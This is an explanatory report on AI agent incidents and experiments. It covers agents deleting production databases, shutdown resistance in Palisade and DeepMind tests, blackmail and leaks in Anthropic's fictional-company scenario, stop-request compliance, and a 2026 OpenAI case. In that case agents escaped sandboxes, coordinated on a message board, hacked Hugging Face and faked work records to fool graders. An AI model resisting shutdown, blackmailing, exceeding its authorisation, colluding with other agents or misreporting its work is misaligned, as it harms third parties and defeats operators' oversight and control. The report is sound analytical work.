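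The confession is also overstated, since the rule it quotes was about git commands. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and that it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes when prompted for a score. People often explain their mistakes by saying they panicked, so a model trained on human writing would readily produce the phrase. The same agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, which was much easier to check than its own motives. MJ Rathbun could not give a definite account of where its personality file came from, posting "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

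A confession can still help investigators decide what to check. If an agent admits that it never checked which system a volume belonged to, they can confirm this in the log. The agent's quoting of the rule also suggests that the rule was in its instructions, but doesn't show that the agent considered it before acting.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence. The agent at DataTalks.Club wrote its reason for using the "destroy" command before running it. OpenAI found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour much more reliably than monitors with access only to its actions and final answers. But a model doesn't always follow its written plans. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included plans to disclose that tools had failed, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished.

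Investigators would learn more from an experiment than from asking the agent. They could rerun the PocketOS agent in the same situation many times with no real data at stake, labeling the volume as live in half the runs. If the agent deleted it just as often in those runs, a wrong guess about staging could not be the main reason. They could also show a fresh copy of the model a log of a deletion it never made, tell it that the deletion was its own, and ask for an explanation. A fluent confession would suggest that the original agent's confession is very weak evidence of why it deleted the volume.

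### Who was responsible

The Stack quotes a post in which Lemkin asked how anyone could seriously use a tool "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Grigorev instead blames himself for letting the agent run commands that he should have reviewed and for never fully testing whether he could restore his backups. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage and tests a restored copy every day. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) also attributes his loss to improper supervision.

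Excessive permissions and poor backups explain why the damage was so large. With a token that could only manage web addresses, the agent at PocketOS would have received an error message. But permissions don't explain why the agent searched for a token. They also don't explain why, when OpenAI started two models from the same sessions, the newer one overstepped more often. Something about the model must matter too. Tighter permissions would also have been hard to apply to MJ Rathbun, which needed a blog and a GitHub account for the job its operator had given it. The operator could have required approval before each post but chose not to.

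Disregard of instructions explains how the Replit incident began and part of what happened at PocketOS. It explains little about the accounting agent, which had no instruction to disregard, or DataTalks.Club, where the agent and its operator shared a false belief. It also describes the behavior more than it explains it. An agent might cross a limit because it read the wording narrowly, because the instruction had lost its influence over a long session, or because it gave more weight to finishing the task. OpenAI's diagnosis of eagerness and permissive reading of instructions is the best available because it rests on reasoning the model wrote at the time, but it covers only OpenAI's own models, not those used at Replit or PocketOS.

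The parties also have interests to protect. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers. Railway was promoting its own tools for AI agents, and Abdelwahab presents them as the safer route. OpenAI stressed that users had switched off its protections, though it also said the deletions should not happen even then, according to The Decoder.

They disagree more about who was to blame than about what should change. Crane published the agent's confession, but most of his demands concern the systems around the agent: confirmations that it cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, and backups stored elsewhere. He calls the instructions in a system prompt "advisory, not enforcing". If he is right, anyone who gives an agent access should prepare for it to ignore an instruction eventually. But customers can't be expected to do all of that preparation when a vendor advertises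 guardrails against destructive commands, as Crane says Cursor did. In the Replit case, the question of which company was to blame hardly arose, because Replit had supplied the agent, the database and the means of restoring it.

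## Models that avoid being shut down in experiments

Replit's agent hindered a repair, but there is no report that it or the other agents kept anyone from switching them off. Some models have done so in experiments. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour, whatever its cause, that prevents or delays a system's shutdown. Researchers predicted it well before any language model was capable of it.

### An argument about goals

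A machine that chooses actions by how much they help its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task while it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this holds even if nobody gave the machine a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more broadly in 2012 that certain intermediate aims, including staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. This claim is now known as instrumental convergence.

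The argument applies only if the system chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal and staying on makes it more likely to achieve that goal. The system must also be able to foresee the shutdown and act to avoid it, and it must not value anything else more than the benefit of staying on.

The last premise is the easiest to doubt. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have many goals, one of which could be to respect what people want. Staying on might then help with one goal but set back its goals overall. Thorstad adds that an extinction-level disaster would ruin most goals, so showing that a system would resist shutdown to keep causing one requires further assumptions.

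The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more formal version. Under six assumptions about consistent preferences, an agent that prefers what would happen with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what follows a press, it will press the button itself. One assumption, which some proposed solutions give up, is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something nasty but drops it when asked. The dog's preference for eating can depend on whether its owner objects.

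### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but doesn't know for certain whether the plan will do so.

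Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, because a human who always judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacked, so a robot that was already certain of the plan's value would gain nothing from it.

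People make mistakes, and these change the sum. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10 × (0.6 − *e*), which beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equally large and the robot thinks its plan is more likely good than bad, the rule is:

*wait if the human's chance of error is smaller than the robot's chance of being wrong*

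A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should therefore ignore a human who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off using a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They accept that deferring to a human is sometimes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

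The reassuring result depends on a robot that aims to benefit the human but is unsure how, and on a human who chooses well enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the useful range of uncertainty can be narrow, because a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use. The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds new incentives for the machine to disable its switch. In a company that runs an agent, the operator normally sees less than the agent does.

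Neither argument closely fits language models. Developers train these models to follow instructions and finish tasks, but do not give them an explicit estimate of what people value. Experiments are needed to find out how a model behaves when an instruction to stop conflicts with an unfinished task.

### Palisade Research's tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a computer shut down before they had finished a task (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*). Each model was given a series of simple maths problems on a computer it could operate. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. The model could accept this and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

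The researchers then added an instruction that the model should allow itself to be shut down. The only models that still interfered in some runs were three OpenAI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 3 let the shutdown go ahead in every run, whether or not they had been given the instruction.

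Small changes in wording had large effects. Codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it even if the task was incomplete. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt made resistance more common, although OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority. Warning the model that it would "never run again" also made resistance more common in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues caution that this warning is unrealistic and that the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

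A later paper by the same team covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that when given no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Including an instruction in the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs. When they added that this took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

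Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, a rise from 93% to 97% for Grok 4 under stricter instructions. The position of the instruction probably explains the difference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, quotes Palisade's finding that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt. An operator who put the shutdown rule there, where standing rules normally go, could therefore have made resistance more likely.

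Palisade Research repeated the test with a physical robot dog that a language model controlled through a camera and movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room, and it could see a person press a large red shutdown button. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero. Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour is not limited to maths problems.

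### Ambiguous instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They could not do both, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. In the modified test, as Thorstad describes it, the researchers made the priority clear and told the models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. None of the three leading models they tried then resisted shutdown, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have provoked any strong drive to survive.

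The researchers also removed the conflict between the models' instructions and the shutdown, and the models then complied every time, according to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post that discusses the study. This result is consistent with resistance being a side effect of pursuing a task.

A small replication supports both teams' findings. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week student project that ran Palisade's test on OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

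In response, Palisade tested stronger and less ambiguous wording on o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. It concluded that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Grok 4 is the best evidence for this, because it still resisted in two runs out of three when the instruction explicitly covered unfinished work, which left little room for misunderstanding.

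The two sides disagree less than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggested. Palisade titled its later paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, and DeepMind's control experiment points to the same cause. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested this idea by rewriting the instructions as a scoring rule that gave the model points for the shutdown once the warning came. OpenAI's models then avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs, and in at most 2 of 100 when the prompt included a line like the one about never running again. The commenter had tuned the wording on two of the models, so their near-zero rates are weaker evidence, but o3 was not one of them and never resisted.

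Pursuit of the task therefore explains these results better than self-preservation does. Ambiguous instructions do little to excuse the behavior, though, because operators who need to stop a machine in a hurry cannot first run a thousand trials to find wording that works, and they may not have foreseen the conflict when they wrote the instructions. If a model treats an unclear stop order as an obstacle to its task, the operator has lost part of their control over it, even if the model would have obeyed a clearer order.

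### Blackmail in a fictional company

The models in Palisade's test received a warning and reacted directly to the shutdown mechanism. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested for more calculated behavior. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and let them read and send email and discover that their position was under threat.

In the best-known scenario, the emails show that a manager will shut the model down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The model also has a goal that the shutdown would defeat. Extracts in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) show that the story leaves the model few other options. The company's leaders have approved the decision, a colleague has already argued against it without success, and the model has no tools except email. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the manager called off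 the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement of the 2026 work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

Another scenario tested whether models would leak confidential documents, and all 16 did so at least sometimes. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, gives rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o, compared with 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. The rates vary so widely that the behaviour must depend on the model as well as the scenario.

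The study also tested goal conflicts and threats of replacement separately. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to produce leaks, even when the model faced no threat. The threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behavior did not eliminate either problem. The blackmail is harder than the leaks to explain as an attempt to complete the task, because a successor could have pursued the same goal.

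The models also wrote out their reasons. In one extract, a model calls blackmail an ethical grey area but goes ahead because it could not serve its goal if it were decommissioned. This repeats the argument from 2008 almost word for word. The model may have worked out that staying on would help it serve its goal, or it may have reproduced reasoning that is common in stories and essays about AI. In either case, it foresaw the shutdown and acted to prevent it.

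Claude Opus 4's results also show that a single test reveals little about a model. It never resisted shutdown in Palisade's first experiments, but it chose blackmail in nearly every run of one version of Anthropic's scenario. If the model had a general drive to avoid shutdown, that drive should have appeared in both tests.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues cited the agent MJ Rathbun as a real-world warning sign because it attacked a maintainer who had rejected its code, although that case involved no shutdown.

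### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 had behaved this way. They considered three possible causes: training that accidentally rewarded such conduct, side effects of training meant to make the model more capable, and gaps in safety training. They now think the gaps were the main cause. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent in an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

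One test supports this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to depend partly on the name. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so role-play as another character cannot fully explain the behavior.

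The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

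Training on a quite different kind of example worked as well, cutting the rate to about zero with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptations. In these conversations, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave. The AI is never under threat and does nothing except talk. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

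Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, though less. It lowered blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in others the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. It makes sense that such stories would reduce the model's bad behaviour if it learned part of that behaviour from fiction.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The score is less informative for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were trained directly on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Newer models may also have read about the test during their basic training. To avoid this problem, Kutasov and colleagues chose older models that had finished their basic training before the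 original study came out.

Kutasov and colleagues claim only a partial solution. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, cannot fully explain why some methods work better than others, and cannot rule out harmful behavior in untested scenarios. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### What staged experiments can establish

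Researchers often describe such results as scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a system's developers or users. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the earlier scientists read human traits into their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They want research on scheming to continue but to be done better.

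The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal was fairer in 2025 than it is now. One transcript can prove that a model is capable of misconduct, but measuring how likely the model is to engage in it requires many runs in situations that weren't chosen for being dramatic. Lynch and colleagues report rates for newer models but warn against using them to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced misconduct and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they hadn't found a scenario that produces misconduct in that model.

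Contrived prompts are a more serious weakness. A DeepMind team found that scheming fell to almost nothing when they removed phrases stressing the importance of the model's goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Businesses hardly ever use such phrases in their prompts. When a prompt states that nothing matters more than the goal, the experiment partly measures how readily the model follows instructions.

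*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a University of California study that put seven models in situations where following an order would shut down another AI. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the task or any goal. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a friendly history. Instrumental convergence does not easily explain this, because saving the other AI did not help with the assigned task. Imitation of stories about loyalty would explain it quite well. The study avoids the criticism about goal-stressing prompts, but the criticism about fiction still applies because the setting was a fictional company.

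A threatening email can do harm even if the model sent it because it was playing a villain. But whether a model was role-playing affects how it is likely to behave elsewhere, since a model that recognises fiction may behave differently in a situation that doesn't look like a story. The evidence on this is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's 2025 study, models behaved worse when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. In a later scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its operators more often than any other model tested, and it also suspected a test most often.

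Some later experiments have proper control conditions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model decided every case twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as the proposed successor. Most models changed their answer in more than 40% of cases, keeping the old system when they played it and replacing it when they played the new one. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

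The reversal proves bias, but calling it self-preservation goes too far. The models favoured the successor when they played the successor, which suggests that they argued for whichever side the prompt had assigned them. The differences in performance averaged only about two percentage points, and the bias shrank as these differences grew. More reasoning also reduced the bias. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 85.6% with reasoning turned off and 41.6% with it on, whereas one would expect reasoning to raise the rate if the models were calculating how to survive.

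Lynch and colleagues ran a tighter comparison to test resistance to retraining, another form of correction. A model read a transcript in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, then had to label whether that other model had obeyed. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train the refusal out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt instead said that the other label would have this effect, the rate dropped to 16.7%. Only the stated consequence differed, so it must have influenced the answers. The transcripts concerned matters on which Claude models tend to have firm views, and models from other developers mislabelled far fewer of them. Giving Mythos Preview an explicit option to decline reduced its error rate to 4.4%.

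### Stop requests in recorded work

The best evidence on recent models comes from ordinary tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work at random points, inserted a request to stop and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks from each of two sets of programming tests and 50 sessions between real developers and coding agents. They ran 63,000 trials, testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording.

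An agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop, since an attacker could have planted the message in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a stop request came from their operator. With this check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tests, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, the set in which an agent works by typing commands.

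Without the signature check, the results on that set changed a great deal. The last column is for a separate test, in which the researchers hid a stop request in the data the agent was reading. The correct response was to ignore the request.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
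| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 stopped every time when it could verify the request, and it almost never obeyed a planted one. Its 23% on the same tests without verification therefore apparently reflects distrust of messages of unknown origin rather than resistance to shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked obedient without verification, but an attacker could have halted it easily. The planted requests all used the same wording, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, which was also the wording that models obeyed most readily when it was genuine. Other wordings might have fooled them less often.

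In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid, so doubt about the sender does not explain all of them. The models often gave reasons related to their work. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. When the same model was warned that its token budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop at once, it hurried through its fix. Some failures are less worrying, such as the 18.5% in the developers' sessions in which the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

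The developers' sessions also partly answer the criticism about artificial settings. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79 after the stop request, about the same as a reference set of genuine use at 0.81, while the programming tests scored 0.95 or more. The models under test may detect different clues from those the judges detected.

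A low failure rate here is not directly comparable with the high rates Palisade found. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops when asked, and they blocked any further commands, so no model could tamper with anything. A model that persuaded its operator never to send the request would have scored perfectly. They also tested only goals that the task supplied, so they would have missed any that a model had acquired in training.

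In Palisade's experiments, the model could alter the mechanism that was supposed to stop it. *The Law of Stop* explains why this matters. A language model only produces text, which has an effect when a surrounding program carries it out. An operator who can end that program or withdraw its permissions can stop the model without its cooperation. But the operator needs that cooperation if the only way to stop the model is to send it a message, or if the off switch is on a computer it controls.

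## Agents that went beyond the bounds of their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could break into computers, unlike the shutdown and blackmail experiments, which were set up to see whether a model would misbehave. The testers gave the agents practice targets they were authorised to attack, and switched off the filters that normally block such work. But some agents went on to attack companies that had no part in the test, or tried to deceive strangers.

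### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes during training and testing. In spring 2026, many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that fetched it for them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins with the misuse of that service.

On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information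 from the board.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service during a cybersecurity test. A security alert the next day led staff to that test and to the board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The staff who investigated found the intrusion, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. The leaders of that response did not know about the board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

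The main test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them regained access to the internet, and one that had judged its task impossible started a new message board by asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

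On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The credentials were already exposed online, and the agent shared them with the other agents. On 11 July, agents used them and previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

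Much of the activity ended early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Outside investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day OpenAI worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

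### Trying to fool a grader that did not exist

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. During that week, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

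METR found that when the agents attacked Hugging Face, most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) had described the models as going to extreme lengths to get the test's solutions. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had worked out within four hours how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the grader would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the specified weakness.

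METR used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent could have submitted the generated flag and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved anyone's score. Unlike recommenders, which do harm by optimising a measure that their designers chose badly, these agents did harm by optimising a measure that nobody was using.

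Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Concern for their own scores therefore does not explain everything the agents did. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working alone.

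Agents also learned to falsify the records of their work. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic grader. But human supervisors rely on similar records, so the same trick could also mislead them.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates, could remove confidential material, and excluded its own safeguards and response from the review. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because OpenAI's own records support the same account. The classifications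 of motive are less certain.

### Agents that saw the limit

METR found strong evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

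A few agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical." Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Others objected only to particular tactics. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent, which had itself found the stolen credentials, vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

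Other agents objected but then continued. One paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission to carry on. A third acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

No agent alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it, and some of them noted that they had no obvious way to reach anyone. The refusals therefore slightly reduced the number of attackers but didn't help OpenAI notice the attack.

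This is the best-documented case of overreach so far. The agents' instructions limited them to one weakness in one target, and many wrote that they were outside that limit and then continued. At PocketOS, by contrast, the main evidence that the agent knew its limits was a confession it wrote after deleting the database.

### The causes that OpenAI identified

OpenAI puts reward hacking first. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in ways its designers did not intend, and training can encourage it by accident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on,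 as had the severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which is 22% of them, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The difference is even larger when expressed per task:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

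A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

The true number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness. OpenAI counted a task as solved if any model had ever produced the correct answer, and its grader did not check the method. Some of the tasks counted as solved may therefore be impossible ones where a model got the answer by cheating.

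OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, since agents with easy tasks finish early and those still working after several days are mostly stuck. Under either explanation, the remedy is to give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken.

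The last cause is that the agents ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, such as system prompts, filters and automatic reviews. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and other software of a released product. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the same model can behave very differently in another setting, which should reassure ordinary customers to some extent.

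A hundredfold drop in the rate per agent does not make an incident a hundred times less likely, though, because one agent's discovery can serve hundreds of others. If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of opening a route out, and they act independently, then:

*chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

A safeguard that works well for one agent can be too weak for a very large group of agents that share what they learn. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one is practically certain to succeed. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the probability that at least one succeeds is still about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, and safer settings should also make the other agents less likely to join in.

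OpenAI also points to a lack of monitoring. It already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors with this incident in mind, an advantage they won't have in the next one. The lack of monitoring also cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff saw the board in May and again in June, and nobody with the authority to stop the work understood what it meant.

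### A barrier at which earlier models gave up

On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a separate case involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. In an internal test, the model tried to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

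The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way around the block and then submitted its entry. Earlier models had met the same block and given up on submitting. OpenAI explains that they were less persistent and did not find a weakness in the sandbox. It is unclear whether they mainly lacked the skill or mainly stopped trying. Either way, the sandbox had looked secure partly because no earlier model had tried hard enough to get around it.

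The conflict between the two instructions resembles the one in Palisade Research's shutdown tests. It partly excuses the model's choice of where to post, but not its breaking out of the sandbox, which neither instruction allowed. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries built on its method. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not have reversed the leak if it had.

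OpenAI suspended use of the model inside the company and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When it replayed the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. These safeguards were not switched on for the ExploitGym runs.

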